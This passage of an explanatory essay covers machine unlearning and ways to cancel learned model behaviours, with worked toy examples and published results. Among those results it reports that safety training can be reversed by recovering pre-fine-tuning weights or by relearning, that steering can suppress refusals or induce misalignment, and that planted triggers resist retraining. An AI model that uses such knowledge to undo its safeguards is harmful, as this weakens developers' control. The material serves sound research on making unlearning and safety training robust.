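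The reversal works because a mean is calculated from a sum, and a term can be subtracted from a sum. Alkhatib, Xiao and Tay (2026) write in *Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning* that the earliest work on unlearning rewrote learning algorithms as sums for this reason. In *Making AI Forget You*, Ginart, Guan and colleagues (2019) found deletion methods for k-means clustering, which represents each group of data points by their mean. Across six datasets, these methods were on average more than 100 times as efficient as deletion with a standard version of the algorithm.

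A deep network has no such sum to subtract from. Each update starts from the weights that earlier updates produced, so one example also changes the effect of every example after it. Subtracting its effect would require rerunning all the later updates without it. Bourtoule and colleagues add that training uses random mini-batches and can settle on any of many solutions, so it is hard to say which one a run without the example would have reached. An influence function gives only an estimate, and even in the toy model it gave 4.5 instead of 4.

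Approximate unlearning allows a small difference from retraining. Guo, Goldstein and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models*, proposed a guarantee of this kind and achieved it for linear models. In the version with two tolerance parameters, every set S of possible models must satisfy

P(unlearned model is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(retrained model is in S) + δ

and the same inequality with the two models exchanged. The first parameter, ε, limits the ratio between the probabilities. The second, δ, lets events with a small probability break that limit, as *Beyond Uniform Deletion* (2025) explains. Suppose retraining produces a model in S 10% of the time. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.001, unlearning may do so at most 11.2% of the time. If both parameters are zero, the unlearning is exact.

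*Towards Certified Unlearning for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) divides the task into estimating the retrained model and adding enough random noise to mask the estimate's error. In the toy model, the influence estimate misses the retrained weight by 0.5. By a standard formula, adding normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 3.1 to both the estimate and the retrained weight would meet the definition with ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.01, but that much noise would make a weight of 4 almost useless. *The Unseen Threat* (2026) notes that such guarantees assume training has a unique solution, or a unique distribution of solutions, which may not be true of complex models.

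### Retraining only part of the model

Developers can prepare for deletion requests by using SISA, a training method from Bourtoule and colleagues. SISA divides the training data into separate shards and trains one model on each, and the models vote on each answer. When someone asks for an example to be removed, the developer retrains only the model whose shard contained it. The developer also splits each shard into slices, adds them to training one at a time, and saves a checkpoint before each addition. Retraining can then start from the last checkpoint saved before the example was added.

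Suppose we split the toy data into two shards, one with 2 and 4 and the other with 6 and 12, train a model on each, and average their outputs. The outputs are 3 and 9, so the average is 6. Removing the 12 changes the second output to 6 and the average to 4.5. The removal is exact because sharded training without the 12 would also have given 4.5, even though ordinary training without it would give 4.

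With 20 shards of 50 slices each, SISA handled eight removal requests on a dataset of purchases 4.63 times as fast as full retraining, and 18 requests on images of house numbers 2.45 times as fast. Accuracy fell by less than two percentage points. The speed-up is far below twentyfold because eight random requests affect about seven of the 20 shards on average. On ImageNet, a harder image-recognition task, SISA handled 39 requests only 1.36 times as fast, and accuracy fell by 19 percentage points because each model had too little data. Starting from a model already trained on other data greatly reduced the drop in accuracy.

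SISA is poorly suited to large language models. Their abilities depend on training one model on a huge body of text, and developers cannot apply SISA afterwards to a model trained in the usual way.

### Training a language model to forget

Most unlearning methods for language models therefore continue training the finished model. The simplest, gradient ascent, reverses the usual update on the unwanted data:

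new weights = old weights + learning rate × gradient of the loss on the unwanted data

In the toy model, gradient ascent on the 12 moves the weight from 6 to 4.8, then to 3.36 and 1.63. The weight passes the correct answer, 4, in the second step and then moves away faster and faster, because nothing in the loss makes it stop at 4. Gradient ascent can make a language model lose the ability to write coherently.

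Gradient difference adds a term that protects the data to be kept:

loss = −(loss on unwanted data) + α × (loss on retained data)

When the retained data are 2, 4 and 6, the toy weight settles at 2 if α = 5 and at 3 if α = 9. It approaches 4 only as α grows without limit, so the result depends on the choice of α.

Negative preference optimization (NPO) adapts DPO by treating the unwanted text as a rejected response. If r is the text's probability under the current model divided by its probability under the original one, the loss is

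loss = (2/β) × log(1 + r^β)

where β controls how soon the pressure to forget weakens. At first the pressure equals that of gradient ascent. With β = 1, it falls to 18% of that once the text is a tenth as likely as before, and to 2% once it is a hundredth as likely. The model therefore deteriorates more slowly, but the pressure never reaches zero. Toufikuzzaman, Mousavi and Lee (2026), in *BLADE*, use a loss that does reach zero. It makes the model's predictions on the unwanted text more uncertain, up to a fixed level, and then stops.

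Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) works on activations instead of output probabilities:

loss = |activations on unwanted text − c·u|² + α |activations on other text − their original values|²

Here u is a random direction and c sets the length of the target. The first term scrambles the model's processing of the unwanted subject, and the second is meant to preserve everything else. Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *KUDA* that RMU changes only some layers, which users choose by trial and error.

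### What the benchmarks measure

TOFU, a common benchmark for unlearning, consists of questions and answers about 200 invented authors. Researchers fine-tune a model on all of them, use an unlearning method to try to remove 1%, 5% or 10% of the authors, and compare the result with a model fine-tuned only on the rest. Because the authors are fictional, the model cannot have learned about them anywhere else.

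But a high score on TOFU does not necessarily mean that a model resembles the retrained one. Toufikuzzaman and colleagues combine three measures into one score: the model's usefulness on other questions, how low a probability it gives the correct answers about the removed authors, and how little its answers overlap with them. On the 1% version, the retrained model scored 0.655 and BLADE at least 0.80. The retrained model's answers had a word-overlap score of 0.41 with the correct ones, although it was never trained on them. This is presumably because answers to such questions share much of their wording. Lowering the overlap below 0.41 therefore raises a method's score but makes its model less like the retrained one.

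WMDP uses multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity as a proxy for more dangerous knowledge. Successful unlearning should bring accuracy close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options. However, *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper et al., 2025) found that always choosing the longest answer gets 46% of the biology questions right, so a model can score well above chance without knowing the subject.

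Even on a perfect set of questions, wrong answers may mean only that unlearning has hidden the knowledge. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, describe earlier work that recovered information by changing the format of the questions. They define removal by whether the weights still depend on the fact. For example, if the World Health Organization had been founded in 1949 instead of 1948, the weights after successful unlearning should not be predictably different.

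To test this, they used facts that cannot be inferred from one another, such as the years of unrelated events. They applied unlearning to all the facts, retrained the model on four fifths of them, and tested it on the remaining fifth. The retraining could not teach the model the tested facts, so any improvement must have come from information still in the weights. For knowledge from pretraining, the unlearned models recovered at least 88% of the accuracy that the original model reached after the same retraining. This held for RMU, gradient difference and training on incorrect answers, at settings that preserved most other knowledge.

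The 88% includes correct guesses, so it somewhat overstates how much knowledge returned, but most of the knowledge had clearly been hidden rather than removed. Deeb and Roger also warn that tests on facts added by fine-tuning may make unlearning look more robust than it is for facts from pretraining. This is a concern for TOFU, which uses fine-tuning to teach the model about fictional authors. Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, reviewed three families of gradient-based methods and concluded that none is equivalent to retraining without the data.

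### Why hidden knowledge returns

*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (Xiao, Xu and colleagues, May 2026) offered an explanation for why further training can undo unlearning. The researchers applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data varies most, to Llama 3.1 8B's activations on the unwanted data. A few dominant directions accounted for most of the variation, and many minor ones accounted for the rest. Unlearning mainly changed the dominant directions. Further training often reversed more than 90% of the change in those directions, but much less of the change in the minor ones.

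Under a simplified, linear account of training, they derive

share of the change reversed ≈ 1 − exp(−c × variance × steps)

where c is a positive constant. Suppose one direction has 100 times the variance of another. By the time training has reversed 95% of the change in the first, it has reversed only 3% in the second. The dominant directions are shared by many examples, so training on some facts restores them for the others too. The minor directions carry more of what is particular to each example.

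Their method, Minor Component Unlearning (MCU), removes the dominant directions from the activations before computing the unlearning loss, so more of the change goes into the minor ones. They combined it with RMU and with MLP Breaking, which makes the outputs of certain network blocks unlike their original values. Some versions also used CIR, an earlier technique that removes dominant directions from the gradients. The table shows accuracy on the WMDP cybersecurity questions and on MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

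| Method | MMLU | WMDP after unlearning | WMDP after further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 65.1% | 57.6% | – |
| RMU | 52.8% | 28.7% | 54.6% |
| RMU + MCU | 49.3% | 28.8% | 53.9% |
| MLP Breaking | 61.8% | 27.3% | 55.8% |
| MLP Breaking + CIR | 65.0% | 20.2% | 37.2% |
| MLP Breaking + CIR + MCU | 64.7% | 25.9% | 31.6% |

Adding MCU to plain RMU made little difference. Adding it to the strongest combination lowered accuracy after further training from 37.2% to 31.6%. Accuracy also rose less during that training, by 5.7 points instead of 17.0, but about half of that reduction came from accuracy starting higher. Most of the improvement over MLP Breaking alone came from CIR.

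A control experiment supports the explanation. Removing the same number of middle-ranked or random directions, instead of the dominant ones, left accuracy after further training at about 37%. On the biology questions, accuracy with the full combination ended at 26.4%, close to guessing. This is the best evidence here that unlearning can do more than hide knowledge, but the knowledge might still be recoverable by other means. Xiao and colleagues did not test prompts designed to get around the unlearning.

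### Side effects of unlearning

RMU lowered general knowledge scores by about 12 points in the table above. This average does not show which subjects the model got worse at, and a developer may not think to test the right ones. In *Reviving Your MNEME*, Kassem, Shi and colleagues (2025) used model diffing to predict which subjects would be affected. They applied RMU to three open models and, for each, trained a crosscoder on the activations from before and after RMU, using about 200 million tokens of unrelated text. A language model then described the features that had changed and assigned each one a subject.

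The researchers then compared these subjects with the MMLU subjects on which the models had become worse. Agreement was between 92% and 98%, compared with 47% for random choices. Another language model, given only the topic of the unlearning, guessed much less accurately than the crosscoder. The method is promising for deciding what to test, but the score covers only damage that MMLU can detect, which excludes changes such as those in tone or honesty. Retraining the models on text that strongly activated the affected features partly reversed the side effects.

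### What the remaining data can still reveal

Even after perfect unlearning, a model might still produce the output that prompted the request. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, therefore distinguish removing the influence of training data from suppressing unwanted outputs. For example, the toy model still outputs 6 even without the 6 in its training data.

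Real models can do the same. CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on images with Creative Commons licences, can draw figures that resemble Mickey Mouse, because some of those images are personal photographs that include him. A language model might infer someone's health from data about similar people and details in the prompt. Removing more data does not easily solve the problem. To stop a model from drawing Spiderman, a developer could delete everything about comic books, spiders and the colours red and blue, but this would also remove much harmless knowledge.

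Alkhatib and colleagues reply that developers should seek guarantees about a model's outputs rather than try to copy the retrained model. They would prefer a model that trained on someone's data but is guaranteed not to reveal it over one that never saw the data but might reveal it anyway. Their main example is conformal prediction. In a simple case, a developer scores 99 held-out outputs for how much they reveal and takes the 90th smallest score as a threshold. A new output produced under the same conditions then has at least a 90% chance of scoring no higher than the threshold.

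Alkhatib and colleagues also object that similar weights do not guarantee similar behaviour, since a small change in one weight can have a large effect if another weight multiplies it. This is a good objection to methods that only bring the weights close to those of a retrained model, but it does not apply to the definition with ε and δ, because if two distributions of weights satisfy that definition, so do the distributions of their outputs. They make a stronger point when they note that a developer can forge a training log offered as proof of removal.

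An output guarantee applies only to new prompts that resemble the ones used to set the threshold, and someone trying to extract information will look for prompts that don't. If the weights are public, anyone can also train the model further, which the guarantee does not cover. It therefore suits ordinary use of a hosted service better than openly released models. It also does not help people who object to their data being used at all, regardless of what the model outputs.

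### Filtering before training

O'Brien and colleagues avoided unlearning by removing a whole topic from the data before training. They trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens, with and without text related to biological threats. A program searched every document for terms on a blocklist, and in some versions of the filter a small classifier then reviewed the documents with at least two matches. The strictest version skipped the classifier and discarded all of these documents, more than 8% of the pretraining data. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

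The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of text on the filtered topic, more than ten times as much as models protected by existing methods applied after training. Further training on ordinary encyclopaedia text quickly undid circuit breaking, which scrambles activations much as RMU does, but did not restore the missing knowledge in the filtered models. One would expect this result if circuit breaking had masked the knowledge and filtering had prevented the models from learning it.

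Filtering does not stop a model from using information in its prompt, and the filtered models answered well when the researchers supplied a passage containing the answer. Circuit breaking prevented this, but no defence they tested withstood both further training and such passages. Filtering also requires a developer to know before training what to exclude. It is practical for a broad topic with recognisable vocabulary, but of little use for one person's data when the request to remove it arrives after the model's release.

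### What a right to erasure can require

Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right to have companies delete their personal data, with exceptions such as some uses in the public interest. Bogen and colleagues say it is still debated whether this right covers trained models as well as stored data, though researchers often assume it does. They consider it extreme to read the law as requiring a company to delete a whole model, including what it learned from everyone else's data, because of one request. Regulators may still seek deletion of an entire model as a remedy in some cases.

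The right form of erasure depends partly on the complaint. If someone did not consent to the use of their data, retraining without it may be enough, even if the model can still infer things about them from other people's data. If the complaint is that the model reveals private information, suppressing that output may be more relevant. Bogen and colleagues compare suppression with a 2019 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice, which required Google to hide certain search results in EU countries but not necessarily to delete the underlying data. However, a filter that blocks someone's private details may need to store those details to recognise them.

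Deadlines make retraining harder. California's privacy law gives businesses 45 days to respond to a deletion request, which they can extend to 90. By the earlier estimate, 1,000 processors could retrain a 7-billion-weight model in about five days, so a developer could collect requests and retrain once a month. Retraining a 700-billion-weight model on the same number of tokens would take 10,000 processors about seven weeks, which is longer than the initial 45-day deadline.

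The developer also has to find the data. Training collections are rarely organised by person, and the scope of a request can be unclear. Someone who asks for the removal of their photographs might mean only portraits, or also family pictures and photographs where they appear in the background.

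## Cancelling a behaviour while its causes remain

A developer can often stop a behaviour without finding its cause. In the toy model with one weight, deleting the 12 from the data and retraining lowers the output from 6 to 4, but so does keeping the weight at 6 and subtracting 2 from every output. When training resumes, the output stays at 4 only if the 12 was deleted. If the 12 is still in the data, the weight rises to 8, which brings the output back to 6 even after the subtraction.

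Deleting the 12 removes a cause, while subtracting 2 only opposes its effect. Developers have five main ways to cancel a behaviour in an existing model. They can restore some or all of the weights to earlier values, subtract a weight difference that produces the behaviour, retrain against the behaviour using examples of something better, steer the model by shifting its activations while it runs, or instruct it by adding a request to the prompt.

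| Method | What it requires | What it leaves in place |
|---|---|---|
| Restoring | The earlier weights | The data and rewards that caused the change |
| Subtracting | A weight difference that produces the behaviour | The same, and often much of what the model learned |
| Retraining against | Examples of better behaviour | The same, and often much of what the model learned |
| Steering | A direction in the activations, and control over how the model runs | The data, the rewards and all the weights |
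| Instructing | A description of the behaviour | The data, the rewards and all the weights |

None of the five requires knowing which data caused the behaviour, so a developer can use them during an investigation. But the same causes can produce the behaviour again in the next model.

### Restoring and recovering earlier weights

In *Spectral Unforgetting* (2026), 13 of 14 fine-tuned models did much worse on at least one benchmark than before fine-tuning. Restoring the starting weights would repair this damage but lose the new skill, so the method tries to split the change in weights into a useful part and a damaging part.

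*Alleviating the Fear of Losing Alignment in LLM Fine-tuning* (2025) describes a method that restores safe behaviour by resetting only some weights. For each weight, the method multiplies the change since the safe version by the current slope of a loss that measures safe behaviour. If a weight rose from 1 to 3 and the slope is 0.5, the product is positive, so moving the weight back should lower the loss. The method resets such weights in rounds, undoes some resets to protect performance on the new task, and stops if that performance falls by 5%.

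An outsider who doesn't have the earlier weights can sometimes work them out. Horwitz, Kahana and Hoshen (2024), in *Recovering the Pre-Fine-Tuning Weights of Generative Models*, studied models that people had fine-tuned with low-rank adapters and then published with the adapters merged in. One such model isn't enough to tell which part of its weights came from the adapter, so their method uses several models fine-tuned from the same original. It searches for a single set of starting weights from which every version differs by only a low-rank change. The method needed five versions of an image generator and 8 to 12 versions of Mistral 7B, a language model, to recover the original weights almost exactly. Averaging the versions gave a much worse result.

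Recovering the original weights could help an investigator, since many methods of model diffing require the starting model. It may also let anyone who can collect enough versions reverse safety training done through adapters. The researchers left open whether recovery is possible after training that updates all the weights. They knew of no defence at the time, but *LoREnc* (2026) has since described a way to protect models and adapters that kept the method's estimates far from the original weights, even with many adapters.

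### Subtracting a learned change

To subtract a behaviour, a developer can first train a copy of the model to show more of it. Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, then move the original model the opposite way:

new weights = starting weights − λ × (weights of the copy − starting weights)

They chose λ, which sets the step size, by testing on held-out data. To make GPT-2 Large less toxic, they fine-tuned a copy on toxic internet comments and subtracted the resulting change in weights from the original model's weights. The table compares this with other methods and gives each model's perplexity on Wikipedia text (lower is better).

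| Model | Toxic outputs | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.8% | 16.4 |
| Copy trained on toxic comments | 57% | 16.6 |
| Toxic change subtracted | 0.8% | 16.9 |
| Trained on non-toxic comments | 1.8% | 17.2 |
| Gradient ascent on toxic comments | 0.0% | over 10 billion |
| Random change of the same size | 4.8% | 16.4 |

Subtraction clearly worked, and far more safely than gradient ascent. Its advantage over training on non-toxic comments is less certain, because it rests on 8 toxic outputs in 1,000 versus 18 in 1,000. GPT-2 had presumably learned its toxicity from web pages in its pretraining data, but subtraction didn't require finding those pages. In an image model, subtraction lowered average accuracy on eight unwanted tasks from 64.8% to 19.0%, while accuracy on a control task fell only from 75.5% to 72.9%.

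Subtraction is reliable only if different learned changes add up without interacting. Suppose a model multiplies its input by w₁ and then by w₂, and both weights start at 1. For an input of 1, an unwanted change that adds 1 to w₁ raises the output from 1 to 2. Subtracting that change from the starting model lowers the output from 1 to 0. But if useful training has raised w₂ to 3, the same subtraction lowers the output from 3 to 0.

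Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard (2023), in *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space*, state the condition exactly and call it weight disentanglement. If τ₁ and τ₂ are the weight differences for two tasks, and α₁ and α₂ are the amounts added or subtracted, the output on an input x must split into separate parts:

output(x) = g₀(x) + g₁(x; α₁τ₁) + g₂(x; α₂τ₂)

Here g₁ must be zero outside the first task's inputs, g₂ must be zero outside the second's, and g₀ covers all other inputs. To measure how far a real model departs from this, the researchers applied two changes together and counted how often the predictions differed from those made with only the relevant change. In CLIP, a model that matches images with text, such differences were rare near the starting weights and became more common when the changes were scaled beyond their original size. Networks with random weights lacked the property,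 so it seems to develop during pretraining. Fine-tuning a linear approximation of the network strengthened it. In the largest model, subtraction then lowered accuracy on the unwanted tasks to 7.9%, compared with 18.0% without the linear approximation, while accuracy on the control task was the same.

Developers have to measure the side effects of subtraction, because they can't check the condition by looking at the weights. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, says that adding weight differences works because they are roughly at right angles. But in the example with w₁ and w₂, the two changes are exactly at right angles and still interact. *Suppression Sticks, Locality Is Fragile* (2026), which tested subtraction on models that control robots, likewise found that near-right angles did not predict which other skills would survive.

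Subtracting a learned behaviour from a model can have considerable side effects. *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) warns that subtracting one of two similar tasks can harm the other. In *From Facts to Personas* (2026), subtracting a learned role from a language model worsened its performance in the roles meant to be kept, on all five of the paper's quality measures. *Adaptive Localization of Knowledge Negation for Continual LLM Unlearning* (2026) adds that the damage accumulates with successive subtractions. A newer method, *Unmerge* (2026), learns which part of a fine-tuned model's own weight difference to remove, with a penalty for affecting what should stay.

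Subtraction also tends to mask a skill instead of erasing it. In the robot experiments, adding the weight difference back restored the skill. Further training also restored it, much faster than a model that had never had the skill could learn it.

### Steering and retraining against a behaviour

Steering can turn a behaviour up or down by adding or subtracting the same direction. Vetter and colleagues used single features from a sparse autoencoder as directions. Their strongest effect came from turning up a feature for "harmful jailbreak" characters in Gemma 3 27B, which made 62% of answers misaligned, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning that model on harmful advice. In Gemma 2 9B, turning up a feature for megalomaniacal declarations made more than 30% of the well-behaved model's answers misaligned, and turning the same feature down in misaligned versions of the model almost eliminated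 the misalignment.

The features that caused misalignment most strongly were not always effective at removing it. In Qwen and Gemma 2, turning down the most powerful feature did not consistently restore good behaviour, so a feature that can produce a behaviour is not necessarily the one producing it in a given model. Turning up features that the harmful training had weakened often worked as well as turning features down. In a Llama model trained on bad medical advice, strengthening a feature for statements about the assistant's role cut misaligned answers from 22.9% to 1.7%. Steering did not make the models' answers more coherent, so even where it removed the misalignment, it did not return the models to their original state.

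Instead of intervening every time the model runs, a developer can retrain it against the behaviour. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) reports that the choice of examples matters little. The researchers trained models on flawed answers to one kind of task, such as tutoring or giving critiques, which made them misaligned, then trained them on good answers to another kind. Most combinations brought emergent misalignment close to zero. This is useful when the cause is unknown, but a model that answers standard questions well can still be misaligned under narrower conditions, as the experiments on mixed data and inoculation showed.

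Retraining doesn't always work so well. In *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* (2026), one round of harmless fine-tuning lowered a model's misalignment score from 70.7 to 40.8. Steering against the average activation difference between the misaligned and original models helped less. A planted trigger may be especially hard to train away. *Subtract the Corruption* (2025) found that further training did not reliably make a model forget such triggers. The training moved the weights almost at right angles to the change that subtraction removes.

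### How a cancelled behaviour comes back

Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026), in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, tested how long a cancelled behaviour stays cancelled. They wrote steering into the weights of five chat models, to suppress refusals in one experiment and shorten answers in another, and then trained the models further on ordinary data. The refusal edit lowered the average refusal rate on harmful requests from 90% to 6%. Supervised fine-tuning raised it back to 61%, although only about 0.1% of the training examples were refusals. But training reversed only about 0.4% of the edits to the weights, on average across all the experiments. Like the toy model that still subtracts 2, these models had learned to produce the old behaviour another way.

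The result depended on what the new training encouraged. Reinforcement learning on different data, with a weaker signal in favour of refusing, removed only 2% of the effect. The edit for shorter answers survived supervised fine-tuning almost fully in three models but was mostly lost in the other two. So a developer has to test the behaviour again after any further training, even if the edit is still in the weights.

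*Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) studied networks that had learned logical clauses. After the researchers erased one clause, training on unrelated clauses could restore it, and the weights consistently moved partway back along the path they had taken during the erasure.

A developer who still controls the model can cancel the behaviour again if later fine-tuning restores it, but this doesn't help once the weights are public. None of the unlearning methods tested in *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (2026) withstood later fine-tuning. Adding the same unlearning update to the fine-tuned weights reduced the unwanted knowledge again, even when the model had been fine-tuned on the data it was meant to forget.

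### Does the larger dataset win?

*Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) offers a general reason why trained-in behaviour might be fragile. It treats a language model as a single code that compresses all its training data. Pretraining data vastly outnumber the examples used later to make the model safe and helpful, so they dominate the code. Training on new data should therefore disrupt the code for the smaller dataset first. The paper calls this tendency elasticity, by analogy with a spring.

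Suppose the toy model trains on 99 zeros, which stand for pretraining, and a single 10, which stands for safety training. The weight settles at 0.1. If new data lower it by 0.01, the squared error on the 10 rises by about 0.2, while the error on each 0 falls by about 0.002. The loss on the small dataset changes about a hundred times as much, which is roughly the ratio of the datasets' sizes.

Ji and colleagues derive a similar ratio for language models. They assume that the datasets are independent, that there is little new data, and that response probabilities in every dataset follow the same Pareto distribution, in which a few responses are far more common than the rest. In their theorem, compression gets worse on both datasets, which cannot be right for a small disturbance. The slope of the combined loss is zero at a joint minimum, so if compression gets worse on one dataset, it must improve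 on the other, as in the toy model. The ratio still holds after this correction.

A more serious problem is that developers train models in stages, not on all the data at once. If the toy model trains on the 99 zeros and then only on the 10, its weight goes all the way to 10. New zeros would then move the weight back toward 0 and new 20s would move it further away, by amounts that don't depend on how many zeros came first. A real network may keep more from its early training than this, so experiments are needed to answer the question.

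In one set of experiments, Ji and colleagues fine-tuned three Llama models on each of three datasets and saved three checkpoints along the way. They then trained later checkpoints on answers written by earlier ones (backwards), and earlier checkpoints on answers written by later ones (forwards). The loss was lower for backwards training in all 27 comparisons, for example 0.159 against 0.202, though some gaps were tiny (0.1719 against 0.1721). They conclude that returning towards the pretrained model is easier than moving away from it. But the two directions used different target texts, and the earlier checkpoints' answers may simply have been easier for any model to predict.

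In their more informative experiments, they trained models on 1,000 to 10,000 positive examples, either favourable film reviews or safe answers, and then on 100 to 2,000 negative ones. Models with more positive training started with better scores, but their scores fell faster and dropped below the others' before the decline slowed. The fall was steeper in larger models and in models with more pretraining. The pattern also appeared for film reviews when they trained on negative examples first, so it isn't limited to good behaviour.

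The faster fall at first needs no special explanation, since the toy weight also moves fastest when it is furthest from its target. But the toy weight doesn't account for ending up worse, because a weight that started higher would stay higher. Even so, the negative examples were themselves a new target, so a falling score doesn't show that a model was returning to its pretrained state. The researchers also acknowledge that they had not tested elasticity throughout pretraining and alignment.

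Later results suggest that the size of the original dataset is only part of the explanation. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) extends the account to individual training examples. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) examined models whose behaviour had returned to its original score after a second round of training. The models still gave the first round's data a higher probability than the starting model did, generally more so if the first round had been longer, and they relearned the first behaviour faster. A tendency to revert towards pretraining does not by itself explain these differences.

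The experiments of Glass and colleagues also fit poorly with a simple version of elasticity. Chat models mostly learn to refuse harmful requests after pretraining, yet refusal was the behaviour that came back. Which behaviour returns seems to depend heavily on what the new data reward and on what the model can already do, regardless of the stage at which it learned to do it.

### Classifying the fixes for the goblins

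OpenAI used three main fixes for its models' goblin habit, two of which were attempts to remove a cause. It removed the reward that favoured creature words, and it filtered those words out of the training data to interrupt the feedback loop. Both changes affect only models trained afterwards. The filter is the less complete of the two because it catches only particular words, and the experiments on number lists showed that a model's outputs can sometimes pass on a preference without mentioning it.

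Neither fix came in time for GPT-5.5, which had started training before OpenAI found the cause. When staff tested the model in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, they immediately noticed goblins in its output and added an instruction to suppress them. The instruction masks the disposition without changing the weights. OpenAI also published a command that starts Codex without the instruction, for users who want the goblins back.

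OpenAI had also retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, and GPT-5.4 Thinking then mentioned goblins and gremlins less often. Retiring it removed the prompt under which the habit was strongest but did not change the model, which would probably still mention goblins if given the old Nerdy prompt.
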